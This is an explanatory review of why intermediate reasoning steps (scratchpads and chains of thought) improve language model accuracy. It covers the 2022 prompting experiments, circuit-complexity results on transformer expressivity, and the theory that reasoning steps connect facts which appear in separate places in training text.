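# Why generating intermediate reasoning steps improves language model performance

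## What scratchpads and chains of thought are, and the results to be explained

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a language model writes in ordinary language before its answer. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve many problems in mathematics, logic and programming far more often when they write such steps than when they answer at once. The effect became widely known in 2022, and since late 2024 AI companies have trained models to write long chains of thought. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in these models, that the field still has no unified theory of why the steps help.

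### How a transformer writes text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads bring in information from the earlier tokens that matter for the current one. A feedforward network then does most of the arithmetic. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

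To write a sentence, the model selects a token, adds it to the end of the input and runs another pass to get the next one. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* points out that this is an awkward use of a design built for parallel work. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token of existing text. The layers can process all the tokens at once because the whole text is already available. When the model writes, it must produce each token before it can start on the next.

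A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 40 layers, whether the question is about the capital of France or a problem from a mathematics competition. The number of tokens it can write is much less restricted, since its developers trained it on sequences of up to a million tokens.

A result that the model computes in its tenth layer can feed the eleventh layer but never the ninth. Attention lets later tokens use what the layers computed at earlier tokens, but still only in higher layers. When the model writes an intermediate result as a token, that token enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can work on it. A model that writes 200 tokens before its answer runs 200 more passes than one that answers at once, and each pass can use everything written before it.

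### Direct answers, scratchpads and chains of thought

A direct answer is one the model gives without writing any steps first. A scratchpad is a space where a model writes the intermediate results of a procedure, such as the digits and carries of a long addition. In 2021, Nye and colleagues used scratchpads for arithmetic and for predicting the output of computer programs. A chain of thought uses ordinary language, follows no set procedure, and can mix calculation with remarks about what the question means.

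The standard illustration comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more, and the model has to say how many it has now. The same model saw this question in two prompts, each of which began with a solved problem about tennis balls. It answered 27 when the tennis ball solution was just the number 11. When the solution included the working, the model wrote out its own steps, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer.

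A reasoning model needs no such prompt because its developers have trained it, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) traces the idea's popularity to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 followed o1 by about four months and came with a published training method that rewards answers a program can check. By mid-2026 such models were standard, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family offered five or six settings for how much reasoning to do.

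### The 2022 experiments

In 2022, Wei and colleagues worked with existing models that had none of this training, and changed only the prompt. They used few-shot prompting, in which the input begins with a few solved examples and the model continues the pattern. For most of their arithmetic tests, they wrote eight examples by hand, each with a question, a chain of thought and an answer. The comparison prompt had the same questions and answers without the chains of thought.

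The hardest test was GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems that take several steps to solve. The table shows the percentage solved by three families of models: LaMDA and PaLM from Google, and GPT-3 from OpenAI. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
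| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The largest PaLM model narrowly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that was trained on the benchmark's problems and used a second model to check its solutions.

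Small models did not benefit from the steps and often did slightly worse with them. They wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense. Wei and colleagues estimated that steps begin to help at around 100 billion parameters, but their own results varied between models of similar size. PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion, while a LaMDA model of 68 billion went only from 5.7% to 8.2%. Size is probably a proxy for several factors, including the amount of training.

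The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. On problems that take a single operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without a chain of thought. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems that are otherwise easy, a chain of thought raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Outside arithmetic, the results were mixed. PaLM's accuracy at judging whether sentences about sports were plausible rose from 80.5% to 95.4%, but it gained less than two points on a general test of common sense, and GPT-3 lost six points on the same test.

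In one of the toy tasks, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name. The examples in the prompt all used two-word names. On four-word names, PaLM still solved 63.0% with a chain of thought, while direct answers failed. So the model was doing more than filling new letters into a template of fixed length, although the drop from nearly 100% on two-word names suggests that the template mattered too.

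The researchers also read 100 of LaMDA's chains on GSM8K, half of which had led to correct answers and half to wrong ones. All but one or two of the 50 with correct answers were sound. Of the 50 with wrong answers, 46% were nearly right, with a calculation error, a misplaced number or one missing step, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. Using an external calculator for the arithmetic raised PaLM's score only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so calculation errors were a minor part of the problem.

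### Three simple explanations

A chain of thought produces an equation, adds computation and fills the prompt with relevant material all at once. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects with three altered prompts. The table shows the percentages for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters on GSM8K, on two easier sets of word problems (SVAMP and MAWPS) and on the last-letter task.

| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Last letters |
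|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 7.2 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 0.0 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 | 77.5 |

The equation-only prompt tests whether the benefit comes just from setting up the right formula. The equation alone produced most of the gain on SVAMP and about half of it on MAWPS, which are easier sets. On GSM8K it produced none, apparently because the model could not get from the question to the equation in one step. In one problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which applies the percentage to the minutes instead of the points and also gets the sum wrong. Evaluated correctly, the equation gives 9, which happens to be the right answer. With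 a chain of thought, the model first found the second score, 4 × 1.25 = 5, and then added the two scores.

The second prompt tested whether the model just needs more computation before it answers. It had the model first write a row of dots, one for each character of the equation that would solve the problem. Each dot requires a forward pass, so the model got extra computation without any reasoning in the text. Scores stayed at the level of direct answers.

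This is good evidence that extra passes alone don't help an off-the-shelf model, but it is weaker evidence against computation as an explanation in general. Each dot is the same token regardless of what the layers have computed, so it can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. LaMDA also hadn't been trained to use dots, whereas later work trained models to use such filler tokens.

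The remaining prompt put the steps after the answer. If worked examples help by activating relevant knowledge from pretraining, they should also help in this order, since the model processes all the examples before it starts its response. Accuracy again stayed close to that of direct answers, and on the last-letter task it fell to zero. Including reasoning in the examples is therefore not enough to improve accuracy. But the steps the model writes about the question it is answering might still help by bringing up facts that it then uses. The experiment can't rule this out, because the model wrote those steps after it had already answered.

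These three tests have limits. Most of the detailed figures come from LaMDA, whose gain on GSM8K was small, at under eight points, although PaLM showed the same pattern on that benchmark. The wording of the examples also affected the results. Three researchers each wrote a set of chains of thought, and all three sets scored higher than direct answers on GSM8K, at 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6%. On a task of tracking whether a coin is heads up, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% across the three sets.

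### Steps without examples

The eight examples might have taught the model how to solve such problems. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed them. They gave the model the question followed by "Let's think step by step" and let it continue. They then fed back everything it had written, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the next number it produced as its answer.

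A version of GPT-3 solved 17.7% of the MultiArith problems without the added sentence and 78.7% with it, although the sentence contains no information about arithmetic. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples with steps gave 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, so the sentence alone produced about four fifths of that improvement on each benchmark. The sentence improved the largest PaLM model by similar amounts.

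The added text improved accuracy only when it encouraged reasoning. On MultiArith, adding "Let's think about this logically" gave 74.5% accuracy, and even the single word "First," gave 77.3%. "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, both about the same as adding nothing.

Low baseline scores can partly reflect a failure to answer in the expected form rather than a failure to reason. When Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase that asks for the answer, direct accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions rose from 12.7% to 54.3% without any intermediate reasoning. On MultiArith the same change made a difference of only five points, so it doesn't account for most of the gain from reasoning steps there. They found that reasoning steps had no real benefit on commonsense questions.

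The same study also tested worked examples from the wrong subject. Commonsense examples raised accuracy on MultiArith only to 27.0%, while arithmetic examples raised it to 88.2%. The gap was smaller on a multiple-choice algebra test, whose answers have the same format as the commonsense ones. Accuracy there was 31.9% with the commonsense examples, 39.0% with matched examples and 22.4% when the model answered directly. The form of the examples evidently accounted for a good deal of their effect.

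These results imply that models already had the ability to write useful steps before anyone trained them specifically to reason. An explanation of why steps help therefore has to involve both ordinary training text and the design of the transformer.

### The gain in 2026

GSM8K is now too easy to show much. The base model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, which has only been pretrained, solves 93.0% of it with eight examples in the prompt. The gap is as wide as ever on harder problems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the same model in "Non-Think" and "Max" modes. The larger version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 31.7% in Non-Think mode and 95.2% in Max mode on the February 2026 problems of HMMT, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. It improved from 72.9% to 90.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 82.9% to 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that relies more on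 knowledge.

"Non-Think" is a misleading name for the competition problems, because the mathematics prompt included an instruction to reason step by step in that mode too. The limit was about 8,000 tokens, compared with 384,000 in Max mode, so the 63-point difference on HMMT is mostly between short and long written reasoning. The developers also penalised length less when they trained Max mode, so some of the gap may come from training the model to use the extra tokens.

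Comparisons with true direct answers show smaller gains, though on different tasks. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 20.6 points on logic problems about whether one thing is in front of or behind another when its reasoning setting went from "none" to "low". On *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical observations, GPT-5.4 and two other large models gained 7 to 12 points. A model with 4 billion parameters did markedly worse with reasoning switched on, much as the small models of 2022 had. On the commonsense questions of *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points each.

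### Four views

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for these results. They are not exclusive, and the answer may differ from task to task.

1. Written steps supply serial computation: a single pass has only so many layers, and a result that the model writes down can be the starting point of the next pass.
2. Written steps link facts that training text keeps apart, so that a model which has never seen two things discussed together can connect them through a third that it has seen with each.
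3. Written steps make a task learnable from fewer examples, because each step is a simpler thing to learn than the whole leap from question to answer.
4. Written steps copy the form of worked solutions in the training text, and the model does better because it is continuing a familiar kind of document, whether or not the steps carry out the inference they appear to describe.

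## First view: written steps supply serial computation that one pass through the model lacks

On the first view, a model that answers at once fails some problems because it has too few layers. Some computations are serial because each operation needs the result of the one before, so extra parallel hardware doesn't shorten them. The number of layers limits how many such operations a forward pass can perform in a row, but a model that writes down its results can continue for as long as it has tokens. This view fits the 2022 finding that a chain of thought helped PaLM with arithmetic problems that take several operations but not with those that take one. Its main support, however, comes from mathematical proofs about what a transformer can compute with a given number of written steps.

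### Circuits, depth and TC0

The proofs compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, in which each gate reads bits from the input or from earlier gates and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the circuit takes when hardware is unlimited.

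A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Problems are classified by how the size and depth of these circuits grow with n. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved with constant depth and a size that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and all except NOT can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Majority gates make counting easy, and a TC0 circuit can add a list of n numbers, multiply or divide. Without them the class shrinks to AC0, which cannot compute parity (whether the number of ones in a string is odd).

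Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey of this research, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), describes how to turn a transformer into such a circuit. One builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and joins these circuits together. An attention head scores all the earlier tokens at once and then takes a weighted average over them. Averaging n numbers is the hard part, but majority gates can do it in constant depth. The feedforward network does a fixed amount of arithmetic at each token. Each layer becomes a block of constant depth, so a model with 40 layers becomes a stack of 40 blocks whether it reads ten tokens or a million. Every transformer that answers in one pass is therefore in TC0, provided the number of bits in its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The limit holds for any weights, so better training can't remove it.

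### Tracking five objects through a series of shuffles

Suppose that five objects, A to E, lie in a row, and a text lists a series of shuffles. Each shuffle consists of five numbers that state, for each place in the new row, which old place its object comes from. Under the shuffle 2 3 1 5 4, the first place receives the object from the second place, the second receives the one from the third, and so on. The task is to find the final row. A model that writes its steps can record the row after each shuffle:

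| Shuffle | Row after the shuffle |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 5 4 | B C A E D |
| 5 1 4 2 3 | D B E C A |
| 3 2 5 4 1 | E B A C D |
| 4 5 1 3 2 | C D E A B |

Each line depends only on the line above it and one shuffle. There are 120 possible rows and 120 possible shuffles, so a lookup table with 14,400 entries covers every possible step. Working through a list of 1,000 shuffles means repeating the same small operation 1,000 times.

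A model that answers at once has to reach the last line without writing the others. It can combine shuffles before applying them, because two successive shuffles are equivalent to a single one. The first two shuffles in the table combine into 4 2 5 3 1 and the last two into 4 1 3 5 2, and applying these two in turn gives C D E A B again. A parallel computer can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so combine 1,000 shuffles in ten rounds. But the number of rounds grows by one each time the list doubles in length, while the model's number of layers is fixed.

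Adding a list of digits modulo 7 looks similar but is much easier, because the order of the digits doesn't matter. A circuit can count how often each digit occurs and finish in a fixed number of steps. The order of shuffles does matter, and nobody knows how to replace them with counts.

### Why the shuffle problem is complete for NC1

The shuffle problem is in NC1 because shuffles can be combined in pairs. NC1 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with at most two inputs per gate and depth proportional to log n, and it contains all of TC0. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the shuffle problem is complete for NC1, which means that a very simple circuit can rewrite any problem in the class as a question about shuffles of five objects.

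The rewriting turns each gate into a list of shuffles that cancel out if the gate outputs 0 and move all five objects round in a known cycle if it outputs 1. An input bit becomes a single instruction that applies the cycle if the bit is 1 and otherwise leaves the row alone. If P and Q are the lists for the two inputs of an AND gate, the gate's list consists of P, Q, a list that undoes P, and a list that undoes Q, in that order. If either input is 0, its list has no overall effect, so the other list and its undoing cancel. If both inputs are 1, the four lists together produce a new cycle of all five objects, provided the cycles for P and Q are chosen suitably. A NOT gate needs only one more fixed shuffle, and an OR gate can be built from AND and NOT gates.

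Each level of gates makes the list about four times as long, so a depth proportional to log n gives a list whose length is polynomial in n. The trick fails with four objects or fewer, because nesting these combinations deeply enough always leaves every object where it started.

If some transformer could track five objects through lists of any length and answer without writing intermediate steps, the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but no one has proved it.

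### What a given number of steps adds

The first results on written steps concerned particular problems. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. They also showed that transformers with a chain of thought can solve a problem that is complete for P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked more generally what a transformer can solve if it may write t(n) tokens before it answers an input of n tokens.

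| Tokens written | What transformers can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | The sum of a list modulo 7 |
| About log n | Only problems in L | No known case in which the tokens help |
| About n | Everything a Turing machine does in about n steps, and nothing that takes it much more than n² | Five objects and n shuffles |
| About n² | Everything a Turing machine does in about n² steps | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
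| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Systems of linear equations |

L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with only enough working memory for a few counters. L may be slightly larger than TC0.

For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic number of steps means about ten tokens or a small multiple of that. Chains this short add little because there are only polynomially many of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a circuit can check all the possible chains in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. For one common way of representing numbers, transformers with logarithmically many steps therefore remain in TC0.

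Merrill and Sabharwal's central result is that for any problem a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, some transformer can solve it with t(n) written tokens. In notation, this is TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)), where TIME(t(n)) is the class of problems the Turing machine can solve and CoT(t(n)) is the class a transformer can solve. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. At each step, its head reads the symbol in one cell of a tape, and a finite table of rules determines what the head writes there, which way it moves to the next cell, and which internal state the machine enters.

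In the proof, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. The model holds no copy of the tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol under the head at each step. Attention first combines all the recorded moves to get the head's current position. It then finds the most recent step at which the head was at that cell and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote there. If there was no such step, the cell is blank or still holds part of the input. A feedforward network then looks up the rule for the symbol and the current state, which gives the next token.

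Attention computes averages, not sums, so at the i-th token the model has the position x divided by i. This makes positions hard to compare directly, because cell 3 appears as 3/10 at token 10 and 3/25 at token 25. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with the normalisation that transformers already apply within their layers. They form the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and scale it to length 1, which cancels the i. The dot product of two such lists is 1 if the positions are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can find the matching position.

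A Turing machine can also simulate the transformer, which gives upper bounds on what the transformer can compute. The machine simulates n + t(n) passes, each attending to at most n + t(n) tokens, so its running time is roughly n² + t(n)². If it stores only the written tokens and recomputes everything else, it needs about t(n) + log n memory. With polynomially many steps, the upper and lower bounds match, and the transformers solve exactly the problems in P.

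### Circuits written out gate by gate

Li and colleagues proved a similar theorem with circuits in place of Turing machines. A transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, each the output of one gate. The position encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence, stores the type of the next gate and the location of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input bits, the feedforward network combines them, and the model writes the result. The circuit's depth doesn't matter, because each bit the model writes goes back in at the first layer. Li and colleagues use the same point to explain why the dots prompt of 2022 failed. The construction builds the circuit into the model, so it needs a different model for each input length.

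Their theorem also covers models with constant precision, whose internal numbers have the same number of bits however long the input is. This is closer to practice, where models compute with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Li and colleagues proved that such a model can solve only problems in AC0 if it answers without writing steps. Tracking shuffles of five objects is provably outside AC0, but a model can do it by writing about n tokens, so the advantage of written steps in this setting doesn't rest on any conjecture.

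They then trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks: the shuffle problem, addition modulo a small number, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and evaluating a Boolean circuit given in the input. The addition task is easy to do in parallel, but the other three are inherently serial under standard conjectures. They varied the number of layers and trained a separate model for each task and input length, with a budget of a million batches of 64 new examples.

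A chain of thought might help in such an experiment just because training on every intermediate row gives the model far more information per example than training on only the final row. Li and colleagues therefore added a "hint" condition, in which the model learned to output the intermediate results as it read the input but could not read them back. Chains of thought beat hints on all three serial tasks, by a wide margin when the model had few layers. On the shuffles, accuracy without a chain of thought was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. With a chain of thought, one layer can be enough for repeated squaring. On modular addition, shallow models with hints did well at moderate lengths, and chains of thought mainly helped with long inputs.

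The hint condition makes it hard to attribute the gain to extra teaching alone. But the models that failed may still have had enough layers. A moderately deep model could handle a list of moderate length by combining shuffles in pairs, and training may have failed to find that method.

### How many steps a problem needs

If written steps help because they supply serial computation, some problems should need a minimum number of them. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite Bavandpour and colleagues (2025), who derived such minimums for a range of algorithmic problems. These minimums apply to transformers with hard attention, in which a head attends only to the highest-scoring tokens.

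Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, asked whether many short chains can replace one long chain. This tests the view well because it separates serial computation from the total amount of computation. The model receives the links of a network in random order, along with a starting point and two possible destinations, and must decide which destination is connected to the start. They proved that one chain of polynomial length can solve the problem, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing. Each short chain stays inside TC0, and a majority gate can take the vote, so the whole procedure also stays inside TC0. The proof that short chains fail assumes that TC0 does not contain all of L.

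To get more exact bounds, they replaced the transformer with a simpler model in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point. When the network consists of two separate paths of length L, L − 1 lookups are always enough to find the answer. With (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, every method is right exactly half the time. In another family of networks, the path has d junctions in a row, each with a short and a long route to the next. If the reasoning chains are somewhat too short for these networks, the number of chains needed for a reliable majority vote grows exponentially with d.

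The argument assumes that transformers behave like this simpler model. A pass through many layers might follow several links at once, although a fixed number of links per token would only change the bounds by a constant factor. Experiments broadly support the argument. For both a small transformer trained for the task and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, there was a range of chain lengths in which shortening the chains slightly meant that many more were needed to reach the same accuracy.

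Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-for-Accuracy*, varied the number of steps a model could write on tasks built from running totals. Accuracy stayed flat until the model could write as many steps as the number of serial steps the task called for, then rose, as the first view predicts. But constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compute running totals, so the TC0 limit can't explain why accuracy stayed flat at first. It probably did so because trained models do the additions one after another.

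### Growing inputs, ideal weights and idealised attention

The limits on direct answers apply to inputs of unbounded length, but actual models have a maximum length. Li and colleagues wrote each shuffle as seven tokens. A million tokens, the longest sequences on which DeepSeek trained its 40-layer model, would hold about 143,000 shuffles, and combining them in pairs would take 18 rounds. If each round needs only a layer or two, 40 layers could in principle handle any list that fits into the input. The shuffle problem is therefore a rather weak example of a practical shortage of layers, though it is important in the proofs. Repeated squaring is a better example, because cryptographers conjecture that, for suitably chosen numbers, no parallel method is substantially faster than squaring n times in a row. If so, a model with a few dozen layers could complete only a modest number of squarings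 in one pass.

The word problems of 2022 need far less serial computation. A GSM8K problem takes a handful of operations, and the large models that failed such problems had dozens of layers. A lack of depth, in the sense of these theorems, therefore doesn't explain why LaMDA applied a 25% increase to the minutes instead of the points. Either trained models use their layers inefficiently, so that one operation takes up many of them, or written steps help with such problems for some other reason.

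Expressivity results describe what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights, so the negative results hold however the model is trained. The positive results are weaker because, as Merrill and Sabharwal caution, a transformer may not learn to use its steps in the way their proof describes.

Their construction also differs from standard transformers. Each head spreads its attention evenly over the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest, whereas the usual softmax attention gives every token some weight. A token can't attend to itself, the normalisation can act on a selected part of the model's internal numbers, and the precision grows with the logarithm of the total length. At least the first difference seems unnecessary. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, Jiang and colleagues proved in 2026 that transformers with softmax attention and logarithmic precision can simulate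 any Turing machine if they can write unlimited steps.

The negative result also has a gap. Computers round after every addition of floating-point numbers, the usual format, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of its terms. Li and colleagues left open whether transformers of logarithmic precision that add this way are still in TC0. The limit also assumes that each token passes through the layers once, which is not true of designs with recurrent depth.

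### The unproved separations in late 2026

For models with logarithmic precision, the case for written steps depends on the belief that TC0 is smaller than NC1, L or P. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that nobody knew whether TC0 differs even from P. NC1 lies between TC0 and P, so whether it differs from TC0 was also unknown.

Several famous questions in complexity theory were settled that autumn. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an internal OpenAI model, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of early October. One proves that randomness does not enlarge the class L, but none separates TC0 from NC1. Another lowers the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4, which bears on a smaller point in Merrill and Sabharwal's work. They showed that about n written steps are not enough for all context-free languages,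 a class that covers nested structures such as balanced brackets, unless some method can parse them in roughly quadratic time. The fastest known parsers rely on matrix multiplication, so they are now closer to quadratic time but still slower than it.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not imply a similar separation for Boolean circuits or provide a technique for proving one. Whether TC0 and NC1 are equal therefore appears to remain an open question in December 2026.

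Wide agreement among experts is some, but limited, evidence that the classes differ. That same autumn, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which researchers had based many conditional results, turned out to be false. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models produced the proof.

If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five objects through lists of any length and answer in one pass. Its layers might have to widen polynomially, and perhaps very steeply, as the lists grew, and training would still have to find the weights.

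## Second view: written steps link facts that training texts keep apart

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) explains the benefit of intermediate steps by which facts appear together in training text, not by the number of layers in the model. Its example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?", which needs only two lookups, while a large model has dozens of layers. Wikipedia's pages about countries name the capital, and its pages about cities describe the climate, but a page about a country rarely describes its capital's climate. A model trained on these pages has seen a lot of text connecting France with Paris and Paris with an oceanic climate, but little connecting France's capital directly with an oceanic climate. If it first writes that the capital of France is Paris, both halves of the answer resemble text it has seen many times.

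Training data has locality when things that strongly influence each other appear together and distantly related things do not. Most documents have locality because they cover a few closely related topics, and Prystawski and colleagues suggest that human experience has it too.

### A chain of three variables

Suppose that A influences B and B influences C, and that A affects C only through B. Each is either true or false. B is true in 90% of cases when A is true and in 10% when A is false. C is true in 80% of cases when B is true and in 10% when B is false. The probability of C given A is a sum over the two possible values of B:

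P(C|A) = P(C|B) × P(B|A) + P(C|not B) × P(not B|A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A model that has seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C, can learn every number on the right-hand side. It has no examples from which to learn P(C|A) directly, so when it answers without intermediate steps, it tends to give the overall frequency of C. If A is true half the time, that frequency is 45%. The model then answers 0.45 whether A is true or false, although the correct probability is 0.73 when A is true and 0.17 when A is false.

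If the model writes a value for B first, it writes "true" in 90% of runs and then gives C a probability of 0.8. In the other runs it writes "false" and gives C a probability of 0.1. Each run's estimate is therefore wrong, and only the average over many runs approaches 0.73. This error matters less for facts like the capital of France, where the intermediate step has only one correct value.

### The reasoning gap theorem

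The reasoning gap is the difference in error between a direct estimate and one reached through intermediate variables. Prystawski and colleagues proved that this gap exists under the following assumptions:

- The variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, and each has k possible values.
- Every training example contains two neighbouring variables and nothing else.
- The model q minimises the risk R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q).

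H is cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, which is high when the model gives a low probability to what occurs. Here p is the distribution of the training data, and u is a uniform distribution over all possible sequences. The second term pulls the model towards treating all values as equally likely.

The proof uses the fact that the distribution minimizing a weighted sum of two cross-entropy terms is the weighted average of their target distributions. For neighbouring variables, the model therefore learns a weighted average of the true probability and the uniform probability 1/k. Variables further apart never occur together in the training data, so only the uniform term applies and the model's direct estimate is exactly 1/k.

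A chained estimate is also a mixture, and its weight on the true probability, w, is the product of the weights for the individual links. The squared bias of the chained estimate is (1 − w)² times that of the direct one, so it is smaller unless the true probability is 1/k, in which case neither estimate is biased. With two links that each put a weight of 0.9 on the truth, w is 0.81 and the squared bias is 96% lower than that of the direct estimate. With ten such links, w is only 0.35 and the reduction is 58%, so the advantage shrinks as imperfect links are added.

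The proof also needs a symmetry condition: for each value of the later variable, its probabilities given each value of the earlier one must add up to 1. The example above violates this condition, because 0.8 and 0.1 add up to 0.9. The condition is not needed if the model falls back on overall frequencies instead of 1/k. With that fallback and weights of 0.9, the chained estimate in the example is 0.81 × 0.73 + 0.19 × 0.45, or about 0.68, while the direct estimate is 0.45.

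The theorem lets q be any probability distribution, so the gap doesn't come from a limit on what the model can compute. But the gap depends largely on the theorem's assumptions, under which nothing leads the model to predict an unseen pair correctly. A real network might learn the connection between A and C from examples of A with B and B with C.

### Networks of 100 variables

To find out what trained transformers do, Prystawski and colleagues generated Bayes nets, which are networks of variables whose links specify how each one affects the next. Each network had 100 true-or-false variables and 100 random links. The researchers favoured strong links because, with weak ones, a variable's overall frequency is nearly the right answer. In each network they picked 50 pairs of variables that were closely related but not directly linked. They held out 25 of these pairs, so no training example contained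 both variables from a held-out pair.

They then trained a separate 10-layer transformer with 33 million parameters on a million samples from each of ten networks. A sample was a list of variables with their values, such as "X42=1", in random order. The researchers compared three kinds of training data:

- **Local:** each sample contained a variable and others within a certain distance of it in the network, with a fifth of them dropped at random.
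- **Wrongly local:** the samples followed the neighbourhoods of a different network, so the variables in a sample usually had little influence on each other.
- **Fully observed:** each sample contained all the variables, apart from those removed to keep the held-out pairs separate.

After training, the model estimated the probability of one variable given another in four ways. In a direct estimate, it wrote no intermediate variables. In a scaffolded estimate, it filled in the smallest set of variables that separates the two, meaning that once those values are known, one variable gives no further information about the other. Prystawski and colleagues note that this set usually contained only one or two variables. In free generation, the model chose which variables to write before it reached the target. In a control condition, it filled in irrelevant variables. All estimates with intermediate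 steps were averages over ten runs.

With local data, free generation was much more accurate than direct estimates on the held-out pairs and about as accurate as the ideal scaffold. Irrelevant steps barely changed the error. Free generation with local data also had the lowest error of any combination of method and training data. With fully observed data, free generation and direct estimates were about equally accurate, and with wrongly local data all four methods did badly.

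The next table shows the mean squared difference between the model's estimates and the overall frequency of the target variable. A low number means that the variable the model was given had little effect on its estimates.

| Estimate | Local | Wrongly local | Fully observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.115 | 0.029 | 0.086 |
| Scaffolded | 0.132 | 0.048 | 0.107 |
| Free generation | 0.123 | 0.049 | 0.120 |
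| Irrelevant steps | 0.116 | 0.035 | 0.089 |

The model clearly fell back on overall frequencies when it was trained on wrongly local data. When it was trained on local data, its direct estimates were almost as far from those frequencies as its estimates with steps. It had apparently learned something about pairs it had never seen together, but not accurately enough.

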